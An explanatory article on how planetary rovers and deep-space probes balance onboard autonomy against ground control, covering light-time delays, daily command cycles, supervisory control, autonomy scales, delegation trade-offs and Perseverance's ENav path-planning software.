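# Onboard autonomy under ground control in planetary rovers and deep-space missions

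## How spacecraft are commanded across long delays

Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars and more than an hour to reach Saturn, so operators cannot steer a distant spacecraft in real time. They write its instructions in advance and learn the outcome later. The operators and their computers and antennas make up ground control, or "the ground" for short. Because the ground cannot react in time to a rock in front of a wheel or a valve that sticks, space agencies have moved some choices into the spacecraft's own software. Onboard autonomy is the ability of that software to choose actions without waiting for a command from Earth. Delegation means giving the software a class of decisions to make within limits that the ground sets and can change.

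NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California runs some of the best-documented examples, including the Mars rovers Curiosity, which landed in 2012, and Perseverance, which landed in 2021. It also ran an earlier one, Deep Space 1, a probe that tested new technologies in flight, including software that planned the probe's activities.

### How long a signal takes

Radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 299,792 km per second. The one-way delay is the distance divided by that speed, and the round-trip light time, which a signal needs to reach the spacecraft and return, is twice as long. Space.com's *Distance to Mars* gives an average distance between Earth and Mars of 225 million km, so that

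225,000,000 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 750 s ≈ 12.5 minutes.

An engineer who sends a question to a spacecraft at Mars waits at least 25 minutes for the answer. As the planets move, the distance between Earth and Mars varies from a theoretical minimum of 54.6 million km to a maximum of about 401 million km. The planets have not reached that minimum in recorded history, though they came within 56 million km in August 2003. The outer planets are farther away. NASA plans to send the rotorcraft Dragonfly to Titan, a moon of Saturn, whose average distance is about 1,430 million km.

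| Target | Distance (million km) | One way (minutes) | Round trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars, theoretical minimum | 54.6 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Mars, average | 225 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| Mars, farthest | 401 | 22.3 | 44.6 |
| Saturn and Titan, average | 1,430 | 79.5 | 159 |

Controllers tend to quote slightly longer times. In ESA's *Adventures in time (and space)* (2020), the operations manager of the Mars Express orbiter gives round-trip times of 8 to 50 minutes, double the agency's rounded one-way times of 4 and 25 minutes.

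Perseverance covers about 98 metres an hour when it drives itself, according to Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020*. If someone on Earth tried to steer it from live pictures at Mars's average distance from Earth, the rover would travel another 41 metres before a correction arrived. The delay is a bigger problem during landings. The one-way delay was 13 minutes 48 seconds when Curiosity landed, and a whole landing fits into the half hour between a problem at Mars and the arrival of a reply, according to ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time*. The Mars Express team had loaded all its commands beforehand.

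### What the ground sends and what comes back

Spacecraft commands usually take the form of a command sequence, a list prepared on Earth that the spacecraft carries out in order or at set times. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, describes how a large and highly skilled team writes out the steps of every activity and builds each sequence to satisfy all known operational constraints. These constraints include flight rules, which are written restrictions that no command or plan may break.

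Command sequences suit spacecraft whose situation controllers can predict. Navigators fix an orbiter's path long in advance, so scientists can plan its observations months ahead, and ESA sends Mars Express chains of commands that last days or even weeks. *Mars Operations* explains, however, that controllers cannot plan a rover's day until they have received data on its condition and the landscape around it.

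The other approach is goal-based commanding, in which the ground states what to achieve and the onboard software works out the commands. In practice, there is no sharp line between the two. *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways of moving the rover. An "arc" command specifies a path length and a change of heading. The wheels turn until at least half of them have made the rotation that ideal flat ground would require, and the rover then stops, wherever it is. A "go to" command names a waypoint, and the navigation software computes one arc or turn after another from its current estimate of the rover's position. The Remote Agent software, which controlled Deep Space 1 for parts of one week in May 1999, went further and made its own plans from goals sent by the ground.

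A spacecraft sends Earth telemetry, measurements of its own state and actions. If the onboard software cannot handle a fault, the craft can enter safe mode, a protective state in which it stops its planned work, stays powered and reachable, and waits for instructions from Earth.

### One sol in the life of a rover

Signal travel time is only a small part of the wait between commands to a Mars rover. Verma and colleagues report that Perseverance's operators typically have at most one opportunity to send commands each sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes. At the average distance between Earth and Mars, a signal takes 25 minutes to travel there and back, less than 2 per cent of a sol.

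Geometry and shared equipment also add to the delay. The rotation of Mars hides Earth from a rover for about 12 hours a day. A rover's own antenna is small and slow, so nearly all data from the surface go first to an orbiter passing overhead, which relays them to Earth (Pereira, 2025, *Scheduling Resources on the Deep Space Network and the Mars Relay Network*). In May 2025, five orbiters served two rovers, and each orbiter also had its own science to do. On Earth, the signals arrive at the Deep Space Network, a set of 14 large antennas in California, Spain and Australia that 40 to 50 users share. Missions submit their requests about 25 weeks ahead, and the first draft of a week's schedule contains on average 375 conflicting contacts, which human schedulers resolve by negotiation.

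The cycle begins in the Martian afternoon, when the rover finishes its work and transmits its telemetry. At JPL, the downlink team works out how far the rover drove, whether a fault stopped it, and what state its equipment is in. This assessment takes two to three hours for the sampling hardware. A kickoff meeting opens the planning day. Kivrak, who kept the mission's notes as a student, describes the meeting in *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC* (2022) as a discussion of the previous sol's plan and the major decisions to come.

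The rover planners, who write the driving and arm commands, then evaluate the new images, sketch a route, and simulate it on a terrain model that combines the rover's stereo pictures with images from orbit. They build the sequences largely from macros, ready-made blocks of commands whose developers ensure they follow the flight rules. The sequence for a complex activity can run to thousands of lines. After validation, the commands go to the rover either directly from a large antenna, which Pereira gives as the main use of the direct link, or through an orbiter, the route described in Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days*. The rover works through its sol alone while the team on Earth waits for the next telemetry.

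Staff schedules follow the same cycle. An operator of the sampling equipment typically plans an activity on the first day, commands it on the second and assesses the result on the third. If the activity has failed, the person who planned it is there to help fix the problem.

Missions have shortened the command cycle by reducing the time people spend working on it. According to Jensen and Winchell (2017) in the *Mastcam-Z team blog*, planning one sol took 16 hours when Curiosity first landed and later took 8 or 9. Perseverance's managers aimed for five hours because a sol is longer than an Earth day. A rover's afternoon data therefore reach Earth 40 minutes later each day, moving through all hours of the day and night in about five weeks. A team can follow this schedule by living on Mars time and working some shifts at night, as Perseverance's team did for its first 67 sols, but people with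 families cannot keep that up.

After a team returns to working Earth hours, there are several days a month when the latest data have not arrived by the start of planning. Planners call these restricted sols. The team then has to work from data two days old, which can rule out a drive to a new target. More than three years before the landing, Jensen and Winchell expected that five-hour planning sessions held between 6 a.m. and 11 p.m. would avoid restricted sols altogether.

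The daily command cycle is a stronger reason to let a rover make its own decisions than the signal delay is. A rover that stops at an unexpected rock in mid-morning normally loses the rest of its sol, no matter how close Mars is to Earth.

### How much fits through the link

An open channel may still carry very little. During the 1999 experiment Deep Space 1 received data at about 1 kilobit per second and returned them at about 4, Nayak and colleagues report. The engineers had compressed the Remote Agent's program file to 4.7 megabytes. At that uplink rate such a file would need

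4,700,000 bytes × 8 ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 37,600 s ≈ 10.4 hours.

This calculation illustrates the data rate, not the actual upload time. The spacecraft was then 126 million km away, and a signal took 14 minutes to make the round trip, according to the mission log in Space Daily's *Truckin' With Hal In Deep Space* (1999). For a file of this size, the signal's travel time hardly matters. The same applies to any large correction that controllers want to make to onboard software.

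The data rate from the spacecraft to Earth limits how closely operators can inspect what the software did. At 4 kilobits per second, one uncompressed black-and-white image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes 33 minutes to send, and an hour of contact returns 1.8 megabytes. Operators therefore have to choose which measurements the spacecraft sends back, and they judge an onboard decision from a fraction of the data that was available to the software.

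### Supervisory control

Engineers studied the problem of delay before any rover had driven on Mars. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, William Ferrell worked on teleoperation, the direct control of a robot's movements by a distant person. He put an artificial delay between an operator's controls and a mechanical arm and measured how people coped. Most of them spontaneously fell into a strategy of "move and wait", as Ferrell found in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965). They made one movement blind, stopped until the effect became visible, and only then made the next. Accuracy stayed high and the cost fell on time, roughly

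T ≈ T₀ + n × d,

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, n the number of blind movements and d the delay round the whole loop. Take a task of twenty movements. On the Moon, with a loop delay of 2.6 seconds, the waits add 52 seconds. On Mars at the average distance they add more than eight hours, and with one command opportunity per sol the job takes about twenty sols.

Ferrell and his colleague Thomas Sheridan wrote in IEEE Spectrum (1967) that the lunar delay might be tolerable but the Martian one certainly was not. They gave the minimum delay for Mars as 188 seconds, which is the one-way time; the round trip takes twice as long, which strengthens their case. Since d cannot be shorter than the light travel time, the designer has to reduce n by letting the machine carry out more of the task on each command. They called this arrangement supervisory control. A computer at the remote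 site handles feedback and routine decisions, while a human occasionally sets it a series of subgoals, adjusts its parameters, and makes up for its limited judgement.

Their design had three loops. One ran through the remote computer, which pursued a short-range goal by itself. Another ran through the human supervisor, who could also guide the arm directly if needed. The third ran through a local computer at the operator's end, which modelled the remote machine so that the operator could try a command and see a predicted result without delay. Rover planners run simulations before each uplink for the same purpose.

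The laboratory's experiments also found problems with how people used automation. S. G. McCandlish simulated a manipulator on a computer, let people practise for many hours, and then offered them automatic routines for parts of the task. The routines eventually reduced the number of commands, but not at first, because people used them to make the work easier and did worse on the part they still had to do by hand. When a routine was unreliable, operators kept calling up the display to check that the system was still working. On a link like that of Deep Space 1, such checks use scarce communication time. Ferrell and Sheridan expected a plain "OK" to suffice after a successful manoeuvre, but they warned in IEEE Spectrum that fixing a failure in a complex system could require a great deal of communication.

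Sheridan later wrote in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics* that the supervisor sends the machine goals, constraints, plans and orders, and the machine reports its accomplishments and difficulties and, on request, sends raw sensor data. He added that this arrangement also helps, regardless of distance, when a task needs faster reactions than a person has.

### Deciding and holding authority

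Supervisory control separates who makes a decision from who has the authority to limit it beforehand or revoke it afterwards, a distinction the word "autonomous" tends to blur. In September 2022 Perseverance stopped on a sandy ripple after 20 metres of a planned 200-metre drive. Its software had measured a slip of 65.5 per cent, meaning that about two thirds of the wheels' motion did not move the rover. The software decided to stop, but its planners had set the limit at 60 per cent. Three sols later they raised it to 90 per cent and sent the rover at the same ripple again, as Verma and colleagues recount.

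Ground controllers can also take back a whole class of decisions. In March 2024, Perseverance entered terrain in which its self-driving software repeatedly found no safe path. For two months, the rover drove only as far as human planners could see was safe, according to Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*. Those 35 drives averaged 43 metres a sol, compared with 130 for drives on which the software chose the route. When the terrain became easier, the team let the software steer again.

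In December 2025, an AI system on Earth, built on Anthropic's Claude, used orbital images to propose waypoints for two Mars rover drives. Engineers tested the waypoints on a full-scale twin of the rover before sending them. They also checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables in simulation, R&D World reports. A program on the rover then chose the path between waypoints. Universe Today wrote that the rover had covered 456 metres "without human control", but the engineers could send, change or discard the plan.

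A limit already on board takes effect at once because the spacecraft's own software enforces it, but a revocation from Earth has to wait for the next contact and then for the signal to arrive. A rover may move a long way in that time; Perseverance has driven 320 metres in a single sol. Ground controllers therefore exercise most of their authority in advance. They also need a way to take back control that does not depend on the software in charge. On Deep Space 1, a separate program in the ordinary flight software could cut the Remote Agent off from the rest of the spacecraft and shut it down. Nayak and colleagues count this among the important reasons the project agreed to let the Remote Agent take control.

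## Deciding which decisions to hand over

Mission teams delegate decisions one at a time. A rover's software may have full authority to stop the wheels but none to pick a rock for study, because the two decisions differ in urgency and in how serious a mistake would be. Engineers have scales for describing how much a machine decides, but choosing which decisions to give it requires judging the consequences.

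### Two scales of autonomy

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes common standards for ESA, national space agencies and European industry. Its *Space segment operability* (2025) defines four levels of autonomy for routine operations. At E1 the ground controls the spacecraft in real time, and the onboard software does little beyond keeping it safe. At E2 the spacecraft stores commands from the ground and carries them out later. At E3 it also reacts to events, for instance by starting a stored procedure when a measurement crosses a limit. At E4 it works towards goals and revises its own plan to meet them.

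Sheridan and William Verplank published an older and finer scale in 1978, in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of undersea robots.

| Level | Division of labour |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human decides everything and leaves only the execution to the computer |
| 2 | The computer lays out the options |
| 3 | The computer lays out the options and suggests one |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out |
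| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer acts and always tells the human afterwards |
| 8 | The computer acts and tells the human only if asked |
| 9 | The computer acts and decides whether the human should be told |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to act at all, and whether to tell |

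The European levels describe what kind of instruction a spacecraft can handle, while Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes how a person and a computer share a single decision, including how much the person is told about it. Long delays make the middle of their scale hard to use on board. Levels 5 and 6 let a person approve or veto an action before the machine takes it, and a Mars rover that needs approval usually waits until the next sol. For most choices, then, either people decide on Earth beforehand or the software decides and reports later.

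### One drive at several levels

A drive by Spirit, one of the twin rovers that NASA landed on Mars in January 2004, shows how much a single rating leaves out. On sol 436 it crossed steep ground on which planners had marked waypoints, obstacles and keep-out zones, areas the rover may not enter. Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone (2007), in *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, break the drive down. Spirit covered 1.5 metres on direct commands and half a metre in a guarded mode, in which it keeps to a set direction but moves only if its cameras show safe ground. For the next 19 metres it used visual odometry, which measures motion by tracking features between camera images. It drove the last 10.5 metres with AutoNav, the software that picks a route around obstacles, in an area behind a ridge that the planners could not see. One reasonable rating of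 the decisions involved is:

| Decision | Who or what decided | ECSS level | Sheridan–Verplank level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route over the first metres | Planners on Earth | E2 | 1 |
| Route behind the ridge | AutoNav, within the planners' limits | E3 to E4 | 7 |
| Whether to stop for excessive tilt | Onboard check, eight times a second | None (fault rules) | 7 |
| What to photograph and measure | Scientists on Earth | E2 | 1 |

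AutoNav falls between two European levels because it can revise the path to a goal but cannot rearrange the day's work. The tilt check has no E level because ECSS covers fault management, like data storage, separately. Calling the whole drive "E3" would be roughly right, but the label would not show that the rover chose its route and could not choose its science work.

A single decision can sit at two levels. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 200-metre drive by Perseverance leaves more than 250 megabytes of navigation images on board. The rover always reports where it went, which is level 7. Its operators usually retrieve one image pair in five and must request any others before new images overwrite them, which is level 8.

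A list of separate permissions is more useful to the people in charge than an overall level of autonomy. ECSS accordingly requires that ground controllers be able to switch each autonomous function on and off individually. During normal operations, a function they have switched off must stay off until they switch it back on.

### Weighing delay against error

A simple test covers most cases. Delegation pays when

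p × V > q × C,

where p is the chance that waiting for Earth wastes time, V is the value of that time, q is the added chance of a wrong choice if the software decides instead of people, and C is the cost of that wrong choice. The numbers in the next two examples are invented.

Suppose a rover finishes a drive with an hour to spare and could measure a nearby rock. If it waits for scientists to choose the rock, it loses the hour with a chance of 0.8. The software picks a worthless rock more often than scientists would, by 0.3, and each such mistake costs 1.2 hours, for the hour itself and the power and data. Then

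0.8 × 1 hour = 0.8 hours, against 0.3 × 1.2 hours = 0.36 hours.

The rover should choose the rocks itself. Delegating the choice would still be worthwhile if it raised the chance of error by as much as 0.66, so the software can be fairly poor at choosing rocks.

Now suppose the rover reaches a patch of loose sand from which it might never escape. Waiting costs it a sol with the same chance of 0.8. The software's added chance of a fatal misjudgement is only 0.002, but the mission has 1,000 sols of work left. Then

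0.8 × 1 sol = 0.8 sols, against 0.002 × 1,000 sols = 2 sols.

The rover should wait. That would change only if the added risk fell below 0.0008, or one in 1,250 crossings. By the statistical rule of three, showing a failure rate that low with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,750 crossings without a failure. *Driving Curiosity* (Rankin, Maimone and colleagues, 2020) reports that Curiosity attempted 738 drives of any kind in its first seven years, so flight experience alone cannot justify handing over such a decision. Engineers do better to make the crossing reversible, for example by having the rover stop after a short distance if its wheels slip.

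The arithmetic is easy and the inputs are not. For p and V, at least, JPL has measured something close.

### What waiting cost Curiosity

In *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (2016), Gaines, Doran and colleagues reconstructed 67 sols of Curiosity's work from activity plans, operations reports and telemetry. They chose three campaigns consisting mainly of driving and remote observation, and interviewed 13 scientists and engineers for 45 to 90 minutes each.

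| | Pahrump Hills | Artist's Drive | Marias Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sols studied | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Distance driven (m) | 152 | 567 | 130 |
| Planning shifts in restricted periods | 7 of 9 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Sols with little campaign progress after a drive, for lack of data | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Sols spent on unexpected extra drives | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Estimated unused capacity (hours) | 72 | 62 | 70 |

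The unused capacity is time when the rover was awake and had spare energy but did no productive work. It adds up to 204 hours, or about three hours a sol. Much of it came after drives, because the team needs new images before it can choose targets or plan the next leg. When a weekend or a restricted sol forced the team to plan several sols at once, the sols after the drive contributed little to the campaign. Pahrump Hills was affected most because it happened to begin just as a restricted period started.

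The 204 hours are an upper limit on what delegation could recover. Planners reserve extra time in case an activity runs long, and that time is wasted when it doesn't. They also ran out of time to write and check commands. Interviewees complained of poor resource predictions and of scientists working on the mission only part-time, and better tools or staffing could address both without new onboard autonomy. The study left out sampling campaigns. It was also the first stage of a project to raise rover productivity, so the researchers had a reason to look for lost time.

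Waiting also had benefits that a count of hours doesn't include. During the Marias Pass campaign, scientists noticed unexpectedly high silica and hydrogen readings from places the rover had already left. If the rover had kept moving to save time, it would have been farther away by then. The scientists sent it back, which took several sols, and concluded that the silica came from one of the most recent interactions between water and rock known in the crater.

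Gaines and colleagues expected restricted sols to become more common as new relay orbiters replaced those that pass over a rover at the same time each day, which would raise p. Some of the same researchers later built a prototype rover that chose more of its own work. *Self-reliant rovers for increased mission productivity* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulated campaign in which members of Curiosity's science team explored an area with the prototype, which stayed productive with little contact. JPL also gave Perseverance an onboard scheduler to recover time that activities leave unused.

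### Directed and autonomous driving on Spirit and Opportunity

Spirit and its twin Opportunity drove more slowly when they chose their own path, although the idle hours at Pahrump Hills suggest that a rover gains time by deciding for itself. In directed driving, where planners on Earth set the path and the rover follows it without examining the ground ahead, they reached 124 metres an hour. With AutoNav, the self-driving mode, they drove at 36 metres an hour on safe terrain and as little as 10 among obstacles, because the 20-megahertz computer often needed two or three minutes to process each pair of images. Running visual odometry as well cut the speed to 6 metres an hour, about a twentieth of the directed rate. Energy and temperature usually limited driving to between one and a half and two hours a sol.

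Directed driving took up planning time on Earth instead. In the first months, planners needed up to ten hours to write a drive of 20 to 40 metres, but with practice they could write one of more than 100 metres in two to four hours. Shorter planning days would have helped, but Biesiadecki and colleagues found that the rover's driving time was usually more limited than planning time, and directed driving made the best use of it.

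The teams therefore combined the two, driving the rover blind as far as the planners could see safe ground, then switching to AutoNav until time ran out. A rover could cover 50 metres blind in the first 25 minutes and another 20 under AutoNav in the following hour. AutoNav alone would have taken two to seven hours to cover the same 70 metres. In one three-sol plan, Opportunity drove 106 metres blind and 284 under AutoNav.

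AutoNav proved useful on terrain that planners could not see. On sol 109, Spirit had to drive over a local horizon 50 metres away, onto ground that no camera on the surface had photographed. Planners could not have chosen a safe path there, so the rover steered around large rocks by itself. By May 2005, the two rovers had driven more than 2,700 metres with automatic hazard avoidance.

People were better than the onboard software at recognising dangerous ground and learning from it. The software assessed only the shape of the terrain, so it could not recognise loose sand as a hazard. After a potato-sized rock jammed one of Spirit's wheels on sol 339, the team needed a week to free it. More than 100 sols later, planners recognised similar ground and commanded the rover to check for slip. The rover stopped with two more rocks close to its wheels. The planners had learned from one example and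 could change the commands within days, whereas changing the onboard software took months to a year.

Planners could misjudge the ground too. Spirit once made no progress on a 16-degree slope, but a few metres farther on it slipped by only 20 per cent on a steeper slope that looked the same.

### Why Curiosity seldom steered for itself

Curiosity carried a faster computer and a newer AutoNav, but its team used the software sparingly. The rover completed about 6.2 per cent of its travels autonomously, compared with about 90 per cent for Perseverance, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). Rankin and colleagues count 1,116.7 metres driven under AutoNav by April 2022, which is at most 5 per cent of the total distance by then. Both shares are low, but the two counts must use different dates or definitions.

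Curiosity made limited use of AutoNav, its autonomous driving mode, mainly because of damage to its wheels. Around sol 490, when the rover had driven 4.6 of its intended 20 kilometres, the team found enough wheel damage to threaten the mission. In JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover 'Takes the Wheel'* (2021), Jennifer Trosper, then Perseverance's project manager, explained that small, sharp rocks had begun to put holes in the wheels and "our AutoNav didn't avoid those". She said that Curiosity "couldn't AutoNav", which is slightly too strong, because the rover used it on sol 665, well after the discovery, for the last 25 metres of a record 142.5-metre drive. Rankin and colleagues also attribute the limited use to the mission's sampling priorities. Curiosity had landed near so many interesting rocks that it drove little in its first year.

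In the test, C was high because nobody could repair a wheel, and q was high because the software did not recognise the hazard. V was modest because AutoNav drove at about 20 metres an hour. So the team had good reason to keep choosing the route itself.

Curiosity's operators still left some driving decisions to the rover. They could set its cameras, path selection and wheel control separately. Where a planned path crossed a small patch they could not see, they often chose a guarded drive, in which the software could stop the rover but could not look for a detour over rougher ground. They also handed over one more decision, the speed of each wheel. All six wheels had turned at preset speeds, which damaged them because some forced others against sharp rocks. A new program, in regular use from sol 1678, adjusted the speeds eight times a second to suit the ground. Rankin and colleagues report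 that it ran for more than 99 per cent of the distance driven over the next two years, and that it reduced wheel damage while making drives about 10 per cent longer. No person on Earth could make those adjustments in time, and an error in wheel speed does little harm.

### Engineers' reasons for refusing

Curiosity's team could cite a specific fault, but mission managers often refuse autonomy for more general reasons. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, by Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, explains why managers regard it as an unacceptable risk.

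Testing is expensive and never complete. Adaptive software can encounter an enormous range of circumstances, and a single test environment may not reflect how it will behave in flight. Aircraft makers can fly their automation extensively before it enters service, with pilots ready to take over, but deep-space missions have neither safeguard. Freed and colleagues reply that automated analysis can find errors that ordinary testing misses. In a controlled experiment on software for K9, a NASA research rover, such tools outperformed traditional testing, especially on errors in the timing between parallel tasks. Freed and colleagues also recommend separating the general reasoning program from the description of a particular spacecraft. Later missions can then reuse the program and check only the new description, which is easier for specialists to read. This lowers the cost of later missions, but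 the first mission's budget must still cover both.

Managers also worry about losing predictability. Before using a Mars rover's instrument arm, for example, planners needed a picture of the ground that would end up beneath the rover, taken shortly before it reached its final position. With an AutoNav drive, they could not know in advance where the rover would stop, or whether one more short move from there would be safe. Biesiadecki and colleagues describe how planners solved this by ending the drive with a guarded move in a fixed direction. The planners still could not know the exact final location, but they kept control of the last manoeuvre. Similarly, the European ECSS standard requires that ground controllers be able to read any value an autonomous function uses, so that engineers can reconstruct a choice they did not foresee.

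The benefit may also be unclear. Sojourner, NASA's first Mars rover, could avoid hazards by itself in 1997, but its cautious operators used this ability little. On Spirit and Opportunity, AutoNav was slower than human-directed driving over any ground that people could see. Freed and colleagues answer that onboard autonomy matters most where conditions are hard to predict, so a command sequence is likely to fail. The rovers' record supports this narrower claim but gives no reason to expect autonomy to help in general.

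The hardest objection to answer is that the software has not flown before. Freed and colleagues consider a long history of use perhaps the best source of trust, but software cannot build that history if managers refuse to fly it. One solution is to fly it when failure would matter least. NASA allowed the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, a program that commanded the satellite Earth Observing-1, on board only after the satellite had completed its planned mission, when a mistake could no longer jeopardize that mission's results.

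## Letting a rover steer around obstacles

NASA's Mars rovers have been able to steer themselves around obstacles since 1997, but Perseverance is the first to do most of its driving that way. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, reports that by 11 December 2025 the rover had driven 31.9 kilometres, three quarters of its total distance, on paths chosen by its own software. People on Earth still choose the rover's destination and the areas it must avoid. Its navigation software, AutoNav, then works out the path using a program called Enhanced Navigation (ENav).

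### What the planners decide

For a long traverse, planners draw the route weeks ahead on images from orbit, at 30 to 60 centimetres per pixel. On the day of a drive they place waypoints along it, at most about 120 metres apart, and mark keep-out zones and keep-in zones (areas the rover may not leave). AutoNav judges terrain only by its shape, so planners must mark anything else the rover should avoid. Rankin and colleagues say this includes possible sand traps, rocks of scientific interest, sample tubes and the helicopter Ingenuity. When planners have fresh pictures of the surroundings, they usually direct the first stretch themselves, up to 30 metres, before AutoNav takes over.

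In August 2021, Perseverance had to climb 84 metres to a site called Citadelle and pass through a narrow gap in a hazardous ridge. Its cameras had not photographed the gap, and images from orbit do not show every hazard. The planners sent the rover anyway, and its navigation software, AutoNav, found a safe way through in a single drive, as NASA's *Driving Farther and Faster With Autonomous Navigation and Helicopter Scouting* recounts.

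The rover's estimate of its own position gets worse as it drives, so the software widens each keep-out zone the planners have drawn to allow for the error. On sol 385 the route ran between two crater rims, each marked off by a keep-out zone. After the rover had driven 470 metres under that plan, its position was so uncertain that no path was sure to miss both zones. It stopped, as the planners had predicted. They then used new images to correct the position estimate and sent the rover through the gap.

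### From stereo images to a ranked list

Olivier Toupet, Hiro Ono and colleagues described ENav in IEEE Transactions on Field Robotics in November 2025. The software looks up to 15 metres ahead for hazards, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025). *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) describes, step by step, the version that existed shortly before landing.

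Each planning cycle starts with a pair of images from two side-by-side cameras. Comparing the images gives the distance to each visible point, which produces a 3D point cloud. ENav divides the terrain into square cells and gives each cell the average height of the points inside it, creating a height map centred on the rover.

ENav uses the height map to make a coarser cost map that covers a larger area. It fits a plane to the points in each newly photographed cell and measures the plane's tilt and the cell's roughness, which is the average squared distance between the points and the plane. Cells that are steep, rough or slow to cross get higher costs. A cell's cost is infinite if it is too steep, if no plane fits it, or if it breaks a keep-in or keep-out rule. Unseen cells get a finite cost above that of flat terrain, so the rover favors terrain it has seen but can still enter unseen areas.

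ENav then lists the paths the rover could take. Perseverance cannot steer its wheels while it is rolling, so every path consists of arcs of constant curvature, with an optional turn on the spot at the start. The default list combines 14 starting turns (one of which is no turn at all), 11 arcs of three metres, and 11 more arcs after each of those:

14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths, each reaching about six metres ahead.

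The software ranks them by a weighted sum:

ranking cost = time for the manoeuvres + terrain cost along the path + cheapest route from its end to the goal.

It finds the last term with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the lowest-cost route through a network, here the cells of the cost map. The ranking is quick because it uses numbers already in the map, but it does not establish that the rover will fit.

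### Checking the wheels and the belly

In *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018), Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues developed a slower test, Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), to address a weakness in GESTALT, the navigation software of Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity. GESTALT treated the rover as a single point and enlarged every obstacle by the rover's radius. This was safe and quick to compute, but a rover could never pass over a rock with its wheels on either side. GESTALT often found no path where rocks covered 10 per cent of the surface. Images from orbit suggested that rocks covered up to 15 or 20 per cent of Jezero Crater, where Perseverance was to land.

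At regular intervals along a path, ACE draws a box for each wheel around the area where it could touch the terrain and finds the highest and lowest points in that box. It then calculates how far the suspension could bend, how far the body could tilt and how close the belly could come to the terrain. The front, middle and rear wheels on one side can each be at their highest or lowest point, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 extreme combinations. Checking these is enough because raising a wheel always moves a suspension angle in the same direction.

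The sideways tilt, for example, follows from the heights of the two pivots that join the suspension to the body:

tilt = arcsin(height difference ÷ distance between the pivots).

Suppose the pivots are 120 centimetres apart and each could end up 10 centimetres higher or lower than expected (the figures are invented). Their heights could differ by 20 centimetres, so ACE calculates a worst-case tilt of arcsin(20 ÷ 120), or about 10 degrees, even if the rover would stay level.

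ACE therefore rejects some paths that are safe. Otsu and colleagues accept these false alarms but not the approval of unsafe paths, because nobody can repair a damaged rover on Mars. Their guarantee depends on the accuracy of the height map. If the cameras misjudge a height, or a wheel sinks into soft soil, the true position can lie outside the calculated range unless engineers have widened the range enough to cover such errors.

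Each check takes an estimated 10 to 20 milliseconds on the rover's processor. Checking at 25-centimetre intervals along all 1,694 paths would take more than 22,000 checks and over three minutes. ENav starts with the best-ranked path and works down. Once one passes, it keeps checking others up to a set limit, then takes the best path that passed. *MLNav* (2022) notes that the best path overall may lie below the cut-off, in which case the rover takes a worse one.

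The rover drives only the first metre of the chosen arc, or the first 30 degrees of a turn, then takes new images and repeats the cycle. If it finishes this move before the next one is planned, it has to stop and wait, which its engineers call "overthinking". These stops slow the rover and wear its brakes. Simulations predicted them in a fifth of planning cycles on difficult terrain.

Abcouwer and colleagues tried to reduce overthinking with machine learning. They trained a neural network on 9,500 height maps to predict which spots ACE would reject, and it reached 95.3 per cent accuracy on 2,500 maps not used in training. The network only helps to sort the list. ACE must still approve a path before the rover may drive it, so a wrong prediction can waste time or lengthen the route but cannot get an unsafe path approved. In simulations, this sorting substantially reduced the number of ACE checks.

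### One choice among three paths

Suppose a rock lies between the rover and its next waypoint. Path A goes straight over the rock, path B bends left across a slope, and path C starts with a turn and goes around to the right. The costs and measurements in this example are invented.

| | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre time | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Terrain along the path | 4 | 4 | 2 |
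| Cheapest route onward | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Ranking cost | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Smallest possible belly clearance | 22 cm | 40 cm | 45 cm |
| Greatest possible tilt | 8° | 18° | 6° |

When Perseverance landed, ENav's actual limits were a minimum clearance of 25 centimetres under the belly and a maximum tilt of 16 degrees. It would check path A first and reject it for clearance, even though the belly might in fact pass 30 centimetres above the rock. It would then reject path B for tilt and accept path C, and the rover would begin its turn.

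In spring 2024, engineers changed the limits to 20 centimetres and 20 degrees, so all three paths now pass. ACE adds a penalty for coming close to a limit. If that penalty is 3 points each for A and B, the totals are 18, 20 and 20, and the rover takes the path with the lowest total, straight over the rock.

### When no path passes

If ENav finds no acceptable path, the rover stops and reports a "no path" fault. Verma and colleagues regard most of these faults as normal, because the rover has avoided an obstacle that nobody knew about. But repeated faults forced planners to steer for two months in spring 2024, when the rover reached steeper and rockier terrain.

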